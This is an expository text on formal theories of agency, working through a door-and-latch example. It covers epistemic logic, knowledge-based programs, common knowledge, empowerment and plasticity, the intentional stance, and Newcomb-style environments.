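Without a clock, the persistent agent cannot know whether the closed door is strained, because it sees C both before and after a failed push. With a clock, it knows that a door closed at time 1 is strained, because this agent can only face a closed door then if its first push failed. It also knows that another push will jam the door, but it still pushes because its rule is always to push.

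The idle agent knows more about the latch than the persistent agent does, although both can observe the same things and neither has memory. The idle agent never pushes, so the latch is fresh at every point in its system. An agent's knowledge therefore depends on which runs are in the system, which in turn depends on how the agent behaves.

What an agent knows also depends on how the runs can start. Suppose somebody may have tried the door just before the two-mode agent arrived, so the agent waits first. At time 0 the agent is in wait mode and the latch is either fresh or strained, so being in wait mode no longer guarantees that the latch is strained. In push mode the latch is still either fresh or rested, so the agent still knows that it is not strained.

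Fagin and colleagues describe a similar effect in a knowledge base, a program that stores facts and answers queries about them. Suppose that whoever supplies the facts always begins with p if p is true. If the first fact supplied is something else, the knowledge base knows that p is false, although nobody has told it that.

The two-mode agent knows just what it needs to know to push safely. This illustrates a general principle that Moses (2016) calls the Knowledge of Preconditions: if a condition is necessary for an action, then knowing that condition is necessary too. To see why, suppose that an agent never pushes when the latch is strained. If it pushes at one point, its rule makes it push at every other point where it has the same local state, so the latch is not strained at any of these points. The agent therefore knows that the latch is not strained.

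An agent that sees only C and sometimes pushes cannot meet this requirement, because its first push may fail and leave it in the same local state in front of a strained latch. This also shows why no reactive agent is certain to open the door, and why randomising does not help.

### The axioms of knowledge

Five rules follow from the definition, whatever the system. Logicians call them S5.

- Truth: if the agent knows φ, then φ is true. Every point is indistinguishable from itself, so φ must be true at the current one.
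- Distribution: if the agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ (psi), then it knows ψ. Both are true at every indistinguishable point, so ψ is too.
- Positive introspection: if the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ. At every indistinguishable point the agent has the same local state and therefore the same possibilities, so it knows φ there as well.
- Negative introspection: if the agent does not know φ, it knows that it does not. The reason is the same.
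- Generalisation: if φ is true at every point of the system, the agent knows φ at every point.

The persistent agent, for example, does not know whether the latch is strained, and it knows that it does not know. Philosophers have objected strongly to the S5 axioms, especially negative introspection, according to Fagin and colleagues, who reply that there is no single true notion of knowledge and that the right one depends on the application.

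Beliefs can be false, so to model them some researchers replace the truth axiom with the weaker requirement that an agent never believe a contradiction. For example, an agent might assume that nobody has touched the door, and so consider only runs that start with a fresh latch. If somebody has strained the latch, this agent wrongly believes that a first push is safe.

All systems obey S5, but some obey further laws. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, in *What Can Machines Know?* (1986), consider two robots, Alice and Bob, that observe their surroundings, never forget anything and then exchange honest messages. Suppose Alice does not know whether it is raining in San Francisco, but does know that either it is raining and Bob knows this, or it is not raining and Bob does not know this.

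S5 permits this combination, but these robots can never be in it. If it were not raining, Bob could send the message "I don't know that it is raining", and Alice could conclude that it was dry. But two robots with no information about the weather cannot discover it just by talking, so it must be raining. The same argument applies wherever Alice has this local state, so she would know that it is raining, which contradicts the first assumption.

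The same combination is possible if the statement is instead "the line between us is working". Alice sends "Hello" over a working line, and Bob receives it and so knows that the line works. If the line had been down, Bob could not have told whether it was down or Alice had sent nothing. Alice knows what Bob could conclude in each case, but does not know whether her message arrived. The earlier argument does not apply here because Bob's reply could not reach her if the line were down.

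### Clocks and memory

A system is synchronous if the agents always know the time, which means that any two points an agent cannot distinguish have the same time. The persistent agent's system becomes synchronous when the agent gets a clock. The two-mode agent's system is not synchronous, since the agent is in the same local state at time 0 and at time 2.

An agent that remembers everything it has observed and done has perfect recall. The definition in the runs-and-systems literature is a little weaker, requiring only that the agent's current local state determine the sequence of local states it has been through, ignoring repetitions. The two-mode agent opens the door every time, but it lacks perfect recall even in this weaker sense. In wait mode it knows that it has already pushed. One step later it is back in push mode, the same local state it was in before its first push, so it no longer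 knows this.

The persistent agent without a clock passes the weaker test, because its local state is C until the door opens or jams. Its local state never records a failed push, so the agent has no record of one to forget. Perfect recall in this sense requires only that an agent keep the distinctions it has already made.

Even an agent with a complete record can lose knowledge, because facts change. In an example from Halpern and Moses, a processor knows at three o'clock that its clock reads three. At four it can no longer know that the clock reads three, but it knows that it once knew this. Similarly, an agent that records everything at the door knows after a failed push that the latch is strained. After a wait, it knows that the latch was strained one step ago.

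Keeping an agent's complete history needs unlimited memory in general, although Fagin, Halpern and Vardi point out that a limited memory is enough for a short interaction. Halpern and Moses find complete histories most useful for proving that something is impossible. If processors cannot perform a task when their local states contain everything they have observed, they cannot perform it with less information. If a task needs very little information, this may suggest an efficient way to perform it.

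### Protocols and contexts

A protocol is a function from an agent's local states to actions, or to sets of actions from which the agent may choose. The rule "push in push mode, wait in wait mode" is a protocol. An agent function is the special case in which the local state is the complete history.

A protocol does not determine a system on its own, because the runs also depend on the setting. Halpern, in *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, describes this setting as a context with four parts:

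- a protocol for the environment
- a set of initial global states
- a transition function, which determines the next global state from the current one and the actions that the agents and the environment perform
- a set of admissible runs

Here the environment acts at the same time as the agents instead of after them. In the door example, it could choose between "give" and "hold" at each step. A push at a fresh latch opens the door if the environment chooses "give" and strains the latch if it chooses "hold". The transition function is deterministic, and all the uncertainty comes from the environment's choice.

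The set of admissible runs captures conditions that no single step can violate, such as "every message sent is eventually delivered". A message that has been in transit for a thousand steps may still arrive at the next one.

### Programs that test what the agent knows

Designers often think of an agent's behaviour in terms of what it knows. A knowledge-based program makes this explicit. For the door, one could write:

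*If you know that the latch is not strained, push. Otherwise wait.*

An agent can carry out an ordinary test, such as "is the door closed?", by checking its local state, but the result of a test for knowledge also depends on the other points in the system. Van der Meyden, in *Knowledge-Based Programs*, points out that this dependence is circular, because the test results determine the actions, the actions determine the runs, and the runs determine the test results.

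The solution is to check a candidate protocol. The designer works out the system it generates, evaluates the program's knowledge tests in that system, and sees which actions the program then requires. If these match the candidate's actions, the candidate implements the program.

For an agent that sees only C and has no memory or clock, there are two candidates:

1. Suppose that it pushes at C. Its system is that of the persistent agent, in which C is compatible with a strained latch. The agent does not know that the latch is unstrained, so the program tells it to wait.
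2. Suppose that it waits at C. Its system is that of the idle agent, in which the latch is always fresh. The agent knows that the latch is unstrained, so the program tells it to push.

Neither protocol agrees with the program, so the program has no implementation for this agent.

Another program has two correct implementations: *if you know that the latch is fresh, wait; otherwise push*. An agent that always waits knows that the latch is fresh and so should wait, while an agent that always pushes does not know this and so should push. Nothing in the program favors one protocol over the other.

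The choice matters in an example from van der Meyden. A robot moves along a line, at most one position at a time, and should halt in the goal region, which is positions 2, 3 and 4. Its sensor may be wrong by one position either way. Its program is "if you know that you are in the goal region, halt". One implementation halts only when the sensor reads 3, since the robot must then be in 2, 3 or 4. The robot never halts outside the region, but it may pass all the way through without the sensor reading 3.

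The other implementation halts when the sensor reads 3, 4 or 5. A reading of 5 would normally mean that the robot could be in position 6, but this robot never gets that far, because the sensor must read 3, 4 or 5 in position 4 and the robot halts there at the latest. A reading of 5 therefore means that it is in position 4. The robot knows more because its protocol makes it stop sooner, and it is certain to halt in the right place as long as it keeps moving until then.

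A clock removes the difficulty at the door. With the first program, the agent reasons as follows:

| Time | Latch, if the door is closed | Does it know that the latch is not strained? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fresh | Yes | push |
| 1 | Strained | No | wait |
| 2 | Rested | Yes | push |

This is the patient agent, the only possible result. What the agent knows at time 1 depends only on points at time 1, and its action at time 0 has already determined which of these are possible. The designer can therefore fill in the table one row at a time, without circularity.

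Van der Meyden states a more general theorem. A program has exactly one system if its tests do not refer to the future, if every partial run that a protocol allows can be extended to an admissible run, and if, whenever an agent does not know something, there is a counterexample no later than the present. Synchronous systems always meet the last condition. The persistent agent without a clock does not, because the only counterexample that keeps it from knowing at time 0 that the latch is unstrained is at time 1.

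A program whose tests refer to the future may be impossible to implement, even when the agent has a clock. In another of van der Meyden's examples, an agent should set a bit to 1 if it knows that the bit will never be 1. If it never sets the bit, it knows the bit will never be 1 and so should set it, but if it does set the bit, the test was false and it should not have. The software method in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) therefore accepts only programs whose tests do not refer to time. It also excludes loops, since an agent with perfect recall may need infinitely many local states to carry out a program that never ends.

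Two protocols may also differ only in local states that never occur. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* calls a protocol a "de facto" implementation of a knowledge-based program if the two agree in every local state the agent can reach, and argues that this is enough for most purposes.

The same knowledge-based program can produce different behaviour in different settings. If the latch may start fresh or strained, an agent that has a clock and follows the first program does not know at time 0 that a push is safe, so it waits. At time 1 it knows the latch is fresh or rested, so it pushes, as in the wait-first plan.

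Sanders found one consequence of this flexibility counterintuitive. With an ordinary program, ruling out some of the initial states only removes runs, so anything true of every run stays true. With a knowledge-based program, it can also change what the agent does, so a statement that was true of every run can become false. For example, the agent waits first if the latch may start strained, but not if the latch is certain to start fresh. Halpern argues that this is desirable, because such programs are meant to let agents with more information act differently.

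### What agents know about each other

When there are several agents, what one agent knows about another's knowledge can matter. Fagin and colleagues describe a sender that wants to transmit one bit, 0 or 1, over a line that may lose any message. The sender keeps sending the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver starts sending acknowledgements once it has the bit, and never stops.

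When the receiver has the bit, it knows the bit's value, because it reaches this local state only in runs where the sender started with that value. When the acknowledgement arrives, the sender knows that the receiver knows the value. But the receiver never learns whether its acknowledgement arrived. If it hears nothing more, the sender may have stopped sending, or the line may have lost the sender's latest messages. If the sender acknowledged the acknowledgement, it would likewise not learn whether that message arrived.

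A statement is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses use the muddy children puzzle to show why these levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either child can prove that their own forehead is muddy.

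Before the announcement, Alice and Bob both know that somebody is muddy. But Alice thinks she might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows. After the announcement, she does. When Bob cannot answer the first question, she concludes that he sees mud on her, and both children answer "yes" to the second question. In general, k muddy children need at least k levels of "everyone knows" to work out that they are muddy.

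For some tasks, no finite number of levels of knowledge is enough. In Jim Gray's coordinated attack problem, two generals are camped on opposite hills. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses, so neither will attack unless he is certain the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and if no message gets through, neither attacks.

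Suppose General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. If the message arrives, B knows about the plan, but A does not know that B knows. If B's reply arrives, A knows that B knows, but B does not know that A knows this. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove in two steps that no number of deliveries allows the generals to attack.

1. An attack has to be common knowledge. Suppose that both generals attack at some point. At any other point where A has the same local state, A's protocol makes him attack again, and because the protocol is correct, B attacks too. The same is true of B. So however many times we move from a point to one that either general cannot distinguish from it, we always reach a point where both attack.
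2. An attack cannot be common knowledge. Take any run in which messages arrive, and consider the last one. The general who did not receive it cannot tell whether it arrived, so he cannot distinguish this run from one in which it was lost. If we remove the last message in the same way again and again, we eventually reach a run with no messages, in which neither general attacks.

The two steps contradict each other unless the generals never attack. The result holds even in a run where the messenger always gets through, because the generals cannot rule out runs where he does not.

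More generally, nothing can become common knowledge through unreliable communication unless it would have become common knowledge without any communication. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five. Even if no messages are lost, a group of two or more processes can neither gain nor lose common knowledge if messages may take any length of time and the processes run at unrelated speeds, according to van der Meyden's *Semantics for Knowledge and Time*.

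The proof depends on requiring A and B to be certain that they will attack together. Suppose A sends three messengers, each with an independent 0.9 probability of getting through. If A attacks regardless, and B attacks if at least one messenger arrives, A will attack alone with probability 0.001. Such a risk is often acceptable in real systems. Halpern and Moses also define weaker forms of common knowledge, for actions that only have to take place within a fixed interval of each other or that everyone must perform eventually. They show that these forms can be attained in many practical systems.

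### Local states and information sets

Game theorists usually draw a game as a tree in which each node is a history. They show what a player knows by grouping nodes into information sets. The player to move cannot tell the nodes in a set apart, so her strategy must choose the same action at all of them. The lecture slides *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* add that she must have the same actions available at each node in the set.

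An information set in a game corresponds to a local state, and modellers can recover the information sets from the local states. In *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, Halpern prefers to start from the local states because circling nodes in a game tree does not explain why the player cannot tell them apart.

He illustrates this with a game by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. Chance takes the player to node x₁ or x₂, and she sees which. She can stop there or go on to a second choice, left or right. By then she has forgotten where she started. Her best plan is to stop at x₁, and to go on at x₂ and choose right. But if she reaches x₁, she seems to do better by switching to "go on, then choose left".

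Changing her plan would be a good idea only if she could remember the change. But she changes it only at x₁, so if she remembered the change she could work out where she started, and the two nodes would not belong in one information set. A modeller who uses local states has to decide whether her local state includes her current plan. Halpern argues that either choice removes the inconsistency.

An agent in the runs model has a local state at every point, even when it is not the agent's turn, whereas standard information sets contain only nodes where the player moves. Suppose a caretaker and a visitor take turns at the door, and the visitor's push fails. Whether the caretaker saw this affects what the visitor can know about the caretaker, even before the caretaker acts.

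In *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2022), Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues present a model in which every player receives observations at every step, even when not acting. The model also separates public observations from private ones, which makes it easier to divide a game into smaller parts and solve them separately.

The runs model has a similar gap between the agent's action and the environment's response. After C·push, the agent knows that it has pushed but not how the environment will respond. No point corresponds to this history, because the times count only states. A modeller who needs such a point can advance the clock twice in each step, once after the action and once after the response.

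### Knowing more than an agent can work out

The distribution and generalisation rules imply that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no real agent has it. Suppose a door displays a 600-digit number, the product of two large primes, and opens if the agent types in the smaller prime. The number is part of the agent's local state and has the same factors at every point, so the agent knows the code immediately under the definition, although no published method would let an ordinary computer find it in a reasonable time.

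The knowledge base has the same problem. Fagin and colleagues prove that it knows exactly what follows logically from the facts it receives, provided that those facts are true and there is no convention about which facts come first. To answer a query, it has to work out whether the answer follows from them. With 100 true-or-false facts about the world, it must consider 2¹⁰⁰ combinations in the worst case.

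One reply is that an outside observer ascribes this knowledge to the agent, who need not be able to use it. When an engineer says that one process does not know that another is faulty, she usually means that the first process could be in the same local state if the other were working. She is not describing how the process reasons. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi say that a process cannot answer questions using such knowledge, which is a tool for the system's designer.

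This reply works best for negative results. If an agent does not know something even in this generous sense, its local state lacks the information and no amount of computation will provide it, which is why a faster computer would not help the two generals. An agent that does know something in this sense, such as the code for the door, may still be unable to act on it. Halpern and Moses accept that a definition meant to match what processors can do often has to account for their computing power.

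The alternative is algorithmic knowledge, which Fagin and colleagues cover in part of a later chapter. Here the agent's local state includes an algorithm as well as data. Given φ, the algorithm outputs "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and the agent algorithmically knows φ if the output is "yes". An agent that tests only the prime numbers below a million does not algorithmically know the code for the door with the 600-digit number. The two-mode agent could use a very simple algorithm that, given "is the latch strained?", outputs "yes" in wait mode and "no" in push mode.

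The S5 rules do not follow from the definition of algorithmic knowledge. An agent can algorithmically know φ, and that φ implies ψ, without algorithmically knowing ψ, because its algorithm may never combine the two. The algorithm can also be wrong, so the modeller has to require separately that its answers be correct. A designer who wants a machine to run a knowledge-based program must still provide such an algorithm for each test. Van der Meyden does this by replacing "if you know that you are in the goal region" with "if the sensor reads 3, 4 or 5".

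## What the model says about agency, and what it leaves out

The agent function and the environment function both turn a history into a probability distribution over the next item. Abel and colleagues point out in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

After the swap, the door is an agent with three actions, C, O and J, and the patient agent is its environment. The door's observations are the patient agent's pushes and waits. Few people would say that the door decides anything, but the definitions give no reason to treat the two sides differently.

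### Empowerment and plasticity

Abel and colleagues look for the difference in how the two sides influence each other. An agent's empowerment is the influence of its actions on later observations, and its plasticity is the influence of its observations on later actions. Over n steps in which the agent acts first, they are the two directions of directed information, in bits:

empowerment = I(A → E)

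plasticity = I(E ↪ A)

The hooked arrow leaves out the observation from the current step, which comes after the action.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a capacity, the most information that an agent could put into a later observation if it chose its actions for that purpose. The simplest case is a single step. Suppose that the agent pushes a fresh door with probability q and otherwise waits. A first push succeeds with probability 0.6, so the agent sees O with probability 0.6q, and

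I(A ; E) = H(0.6q) − q × H(0.4)

where H(z) = −z log₂ z − (1 − z) log₂(1 − z) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability z. The first term is the uncertainty about the observation before we know the action, and the second is what remains on average once we know it. The difference is largest when q is about 0.41, and is then also about 0.41 bits. If the latch is strained or rested, pushing and waiting always lead to different observations, so the agent has a full bit.

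| Latch | After "push" | After "wait" | One-step empowerment | Best expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | O or C | C | 0.41 bits | 0.82 |
| Strained | J | C | 1 bit | 0.8 |
| Rested | O | C | 1 bit | 0.9 |

A state that gives the agent more influence is not always more valuable. A fresh latch is worth slightly more than a strained one but gives the agent less than half the influence, because the extra influence over a strained latch is only the power to jam it. The agent has 0 bits of influence both when the door is open, which is the goal, and when it is jammed, which is the failure. *Active Inference* (2026) finds the same pattern in a maze. The agent starts with 1 bit and has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, after it visits a cue that gives it more information about the maze. It has 0 bits in a place it cannot leave, even if it finds cheese there.

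Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. If the agent could see the latch, it would observe "fresh" after waiting at a fresh door, and "open" or "strained" after pushing it. The two actions would never lead to the same observation, so the agent's empowerment would rise from 0.41 bits to 1 bit, even though the door and the actions are the same.

### How the two quantities constrain each other

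The agent's actions are the environment's observations, and vice versa, so the plasticity of each equals the empowerment of the other. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob. When Alice has more chips, she can make a wider range of bets, which increases both her power to influence Bob and how much he can respond to her.

Their second main result is a limit on the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity. Together, the two account for all the information that the actions and observations give about each other, and this cannot exceed what either sequence can carry. Over the same n steps,

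empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × log₂(the smaller of |A| and |E|)

With two actions, the limit is one bit per step. (Abel and colleagues count the steps from a to b as b − a, which would make the limit zero for a single step. The count should be b − a + 1, since an agent that switches a lamp on or off at random has one bit of empowerment in a single step.)

A mouse in a corridor of rooms numbered 0 to n illustrates the trade-off between controlling an environment and learning from it. Each room has a light and a lever. In room i, the lever controls the light with probability i/n, and otherwise chance does. In room n, the mouse has full control of the light but learns nothing new by watching it. In room 0, it has no control but learns the most. The trade-off applies to a particular stretch of time, so the mouse could spend one period learning in room 0 and the next acting in room n.

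### Whether having both is enough

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent exactly when it has some empowerment and some plasticity. This definition sensibly excludes some simple systems. The idle agent always waits and the timer agent follows its clock, so neither has any plasticity. A spectator who can watch the door but not touch it has no empowerment.

But the test still treats an agent and its environment symmetrically. If the agent has both quantities, so does the environment, because they are the same two numbers in the opposite order. This is right for Alice and Bob, but it also means that a thermostat and a room are either both agents or both not. The test can identify interactions in which influence runs both ways, but not which side is the agent.

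It also works poorly for agents that never randomise. Suppose an open door stays open and the patient agent waits in front of it. The agent's first action is a push, and its second is always a wait, either because the push failed or because the door is open. Its third action is a push with probability 0.4 and otherwise a wait, and it waits from then on. Its plasticity is therefore H(0.4), or 0.97 bits. Its empowerment is zero, because its earlier observations already determine each action, so knowing the action doesn't help predict what comes next. Every deterministic agent has zero empowerment for the same reason. If the patient agent sometimes waited by mistake before its first push, it would have positive empowerment and pass the test.

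The usual reply is to distinguish actual from potential influence, as Abel and colleagues do, following Philippe Capdepuy. Potential empowerment is the largest value that any agent in a chosen set could achieve, so it is positive at the door. But this makes it a property of the environment and the available agents, so the idle agent, in front of the same door, has as much potential empowerment as the patient agent. *Active Inference* also measures potential empowerment, though it says that an agent that always wants cheese would have an actual empowerment of 0.

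Plasticity has the corresponding problem in deterministic environments. An agent that learns its way through a fixed maze has zero plasticity, because its actions already determine everything it observes. Abel and colleagues defend this result by arguing that such an environment could not have turned out differently. They add that one could instead measure how observations influence the agent's memory, since an agent that remembers only its last five observations may find a deterministic environment unpredictable.

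An agent can have high plasticity without learning. For example, an agent that copies a randomly flashing lamp has one bit of plasticity per step forever. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) therefore proposes reporting plasticity together with a measure of how much the agent has changed, such as the change in its parameters or the number of learning steps it has taken.

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, work out how an agent would behave if plasticity were its only aim. Their smallest environment has one state in which the agent's action matters and one in which it does not. Under the best policy, the agent immediately leaves the state it can control, and ends with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 of empowerment. In a larger environment, the agent can cross a bridge to a room where it moves freely or to a room where every action takes it to a random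 square. It heads for the random room. Lucas and Precup note that the quantity their method maximises does not exactly match the directed-information definition of plasticity. Even so, the results support Abel and colleagues' advice that designers should balance plasticity and empowerment.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) sets different requirements for agency: the current state must not fully determine the action, the action must change what happens next, and predicting forwards must be harder or easier than predicting backwards. Whether the patient agent meets the first requirement, and so can count as an agent, depends on how the modeller describes the door. If "state" means what the agent sees, it meets the requirement, since it sometimes pushes and sometimes waits at C. It fails if "state" means the condition of the latch, because it always pushes when the latch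 is fresh or rested and always waits when it is strained.

### Agency and the choice of frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. On their view, we can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that the observer has to make separately. They base the argument on four properties that earlier philosophical work treats as essential to agency:

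- Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
- Source of action: the system's actions originate in the system itself.
- Normativity: the system has goals or norms.
- Adaptivity: the system adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of those goals.

The two-mode agent shows why individuality requires choosing where the agent ends and the environment begins. Suppose it records its mode on a notepad. The agent has memory if the notepad is part of it, but if the notepad is part of the environment, the agent is reactive and observes the door and the notepad. Niels Bohr made a similar point about a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.

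The source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Zachary Kenton and colleagues' definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if they knew that their decisions affected the world differently. The patient agent would follow its fixed rule even at a door that opened by itself after one wait, but a designer who knew about such a door would have written a different program. The patient agent therefore fails this test if we look only at the program, but may pass if we include the process that produced it.

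Goals are the hardest of the four to determine, because one can attribute a goal to anything. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves as if its goal were 20 degrees, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill. A reward that is always zero fits every possible behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. Whether the timer agent counts as a continual learner depends on which simpler agents we compare it with, and Abel and colleagues use the same argument for adaptivity.

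A critic can accept all these examples and still reject the conclusion that the choice of frame is arbitrary. In physics, two observers may measure different speeds for the same train, but a formula converts one measurement into the other, and both agree on whether two trains collide. Abel and colleagues offer no such formula for agency, and they acknowledge that they have not rigorously defined a frame or formally proved their claim. Without these, the claim may mean only that we must say what we are measuring, which is also true of temperature.

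Some facts stay the same in every frame. Moving the notepad across the boundary changes whether the agent is reactive, but the door still opens every time. Some frames also predict a system's behaviour better than others, and how well a frame predicts depends on the system as well as the observer. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose a frame. If that worked, agency would still depend on a frame, but the choice of frame would no longer be arbitrary.

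### Ascribing goals from behaviour

The idea of judging agency by predictive power comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We take the "physical stance" when we predict a system from its physical make-up, and the "intentional stance" when we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg turn this idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a "device" by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues with some unknown rate of error. They give each kind of description a starting probability of ½, then use Bayes' rule to see which fits the observed behaviour better.

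Suppose we watch the patient agent at ten fresh doors, and its first push fails at four of them. At each of those four, it waits once and pushes again, which makes 18 actions in total.

1. A device in their experiments responds to what is in front of it and to its own last action. In front of a closed door there are three such situations: at the start, after a push and after a wait. If a system with two actions has done the same thing n times out of n in one situation, the device model gives this a probability of 1/(n + 1). The total is 1/11 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/275.
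2. For the agent description, let the possible goals be "open the door" and "keep it closed", with weight ½ each. All 18 actions are the best ones for opening the door, which has probability 1/19. With its weight this comes to 1/38, and the other goal adds almost nothing.
3. The probability that the system is an agent is (1/38) / (1/38 + 1/275), or about 0.88.

The method favors the agent description because one goal explains three separate rules. But it averages over all error rates from 0 to 1. So when there are only two actions, a system that always does the opposite of what a goal requires fits that goal as well as one that always pursues it.

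Orseau and colleagues apply the same reasoning informally to three of Dennett's cases. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than any goal does, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the current position, but a goal still describes it better, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. These answers depend on the starting probabilities given to rules and goals, so the definition is relative to an observer.

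Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead assume that we know the system's internal states and how they change. An interpretation assigns a belief state to each internal state. The interpretation is consistent if, after each input, the system's new internal state corresponds to the belief that Bayes' rule requires. If the system also always takes the best action given its beliefs and some reward, Biehl and Virgo call the system and its interpretation together an agent.

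The two-mode agent has such an interpretation. Let the hidden states be "ready", "not ready" and "open". Waiting makes a door ready. Pushing a ready door opens it with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it not ready. Pushing a door that is not ready jams it. Push mode corresponds to certainty that the door is ready, and wait mode to certainty that it is not. A third mode, "done", takes over once the door is open. The changes of mode follow Bayes' rule, and with the usual rewards the agent always takes the best action.

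These beliefs are partly wrong, because a push at a rested door always succeeds. Biehl and Virgo allow this deliberately. A system's beliefs must be consistent with one another and with its actions, but they need not match the real environment. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting on the world. The definition therefore permits a great many interpretations. If the reward is always zero, for example, any consistent set of beliefs makes the system an agent. The definition also excludes systems that update their beliefs only approximately, as most real systems do.

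*Formalising the intentional stance 2* uses only outward behaviour, so it applies directly to agent functions. But if any goal is allowed, behaviour alone rules out very little. Any deterministic agent function is the only optimal one in an environment where every history can occur and the reward is 1 whenever the action agrees with that function. To say something informative about an agent's goal, an observer must therefore restrict the goals or the environments in advance, as Orseau and colleagues do by listing a few candidates.

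### Recovering a model of the world from an agent

In planning, we start from an environment and a goal and look for an agent. Orseau and colleagues start from the agent's behaviour and an environment and look for the goal. Jonathan Richens and colleagues (2025) start from the goals an agent can pursue and how it behaves for each of them, and recover a model of its environment.

We can't learn from the patient agent's behaviour how likely a first push is to succeed, because that behaviour is best whatever the probability is. We can learn much more from an agent that can pursue many goals. Suppose it will push ten fresh doors of the same kind once each, and must first bet either that at most k will open or that more than k will. If the probability of success is 0.6, an agent that wants to win will bet on "more than 5" when k is 5 and "at most 6" when k is 6. Somebody who sees only these two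 choices can calculate that the probability lies between about 0.55 and 0.65. With 100 doors, the same method narrows the range to about 0.595 to 0.605.

Richens and colleagues prove a formal version of this. If an agent achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from its choices. The estimate improves as the agent fails less often and can handle longer goals. An agent that considers only the next step need not contain a model of those probabilities. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The example needs a supply of fresh doors to meet the second assumption, because with a single door the agent could not reach any other state after a jam.

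The result shows that the agent function contains the information, but the agent program may not store the model in a form that it can consult or report. The same is true of knowledge that an observer ascribes to an agent.

### Environments that respond to the agent function

So far, the environment has responded only to what the agent has already done, but in Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle, it responds to a prediction of what the agent will do. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, agents who take only the opaque box receive $990,000 on average, and agents who take both receive $11,000. But the contents are fixed before the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always gives it $1,000 more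 than taking only the opaque one.

A door can have the same structure. Suppose its stiff latch opens on the first push with probability 0.2. The night before, a caretaker reads the agent's program and oils the latch if the program is more likely to wait than to push at its first step. The first push is certain to open an oiled latch, but the agent cannot see whether the latch has been oiled. Each action again carries a penalty of 0.1, opening the door is worth 1, and after the first step the agent behaves like the patient agent.

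| Program | Latch | Value of following the program | Value of doing the opposite at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push first | Not oiled | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Wait first | Oiled | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The better program is to wait first. Yet whether the latch has oil or not, pushing at once is worth 0.1 more than waiting.

No environment function can describe this caretaker, because τ depends only on the history. After the same history, C·push, τ would have to return O with probability 0.2 for a program that always pushes first, and with probability 1 for a program that waits first 51 per cent of the time but happens to push. The second program is worth 0.51 × 0.8 + 0.49 × 0.9, or about 0.85, which is better than either program in the table. So the result that agents with full memory gain nothing from randomising no longer holds.

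James Bell and colleagues (2021) respond by letting the environment depend on the policy as well. In the notation used here, the environment function becomes

τ : H_A × (the set of agent functions) → Δ(E)

This describes the caretaker easily, but standard learning methods can fail. Bell and colleagues prove that an agent that learns how valuable each action is, as in Q-learning, can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy. Every action in such a policy is optimal given how the environment responds to that policy. At the caretaker's door, only "push first" is ratifiable, so the agent cannot settle on waiting first, although that would give it 0.8 instead of 0.74. In some environments, an agent of this kind normally never settles on any policy.

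Decision theorists disagree about whether such agents make a mistake. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, and the agent's choice at the door has no effect on the oil, so the agent should push. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by how good the news would be that one had taken it. Learning that one's program waits is good news about the oil, so the agent should wait. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues for evidential reasoning when agents resemble one another. Its main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the same program. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If s is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, the expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) for defecting. An evidential reasoner cooperates when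 s is greater than 5/7, whereas a causal reasoner always defects.

### Agents that are part of the world

The caretaker can predict the agent because the agent's program is a physical object that somebody can read. The basic model cannot represent this, or anything else that happens to the agent as an object. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI, for example, a "Cartesian dualist". AIXI treats the world as a player treats a video game. The player can affect the game only by pressing buttons, and the game cannot change how the player thinks.

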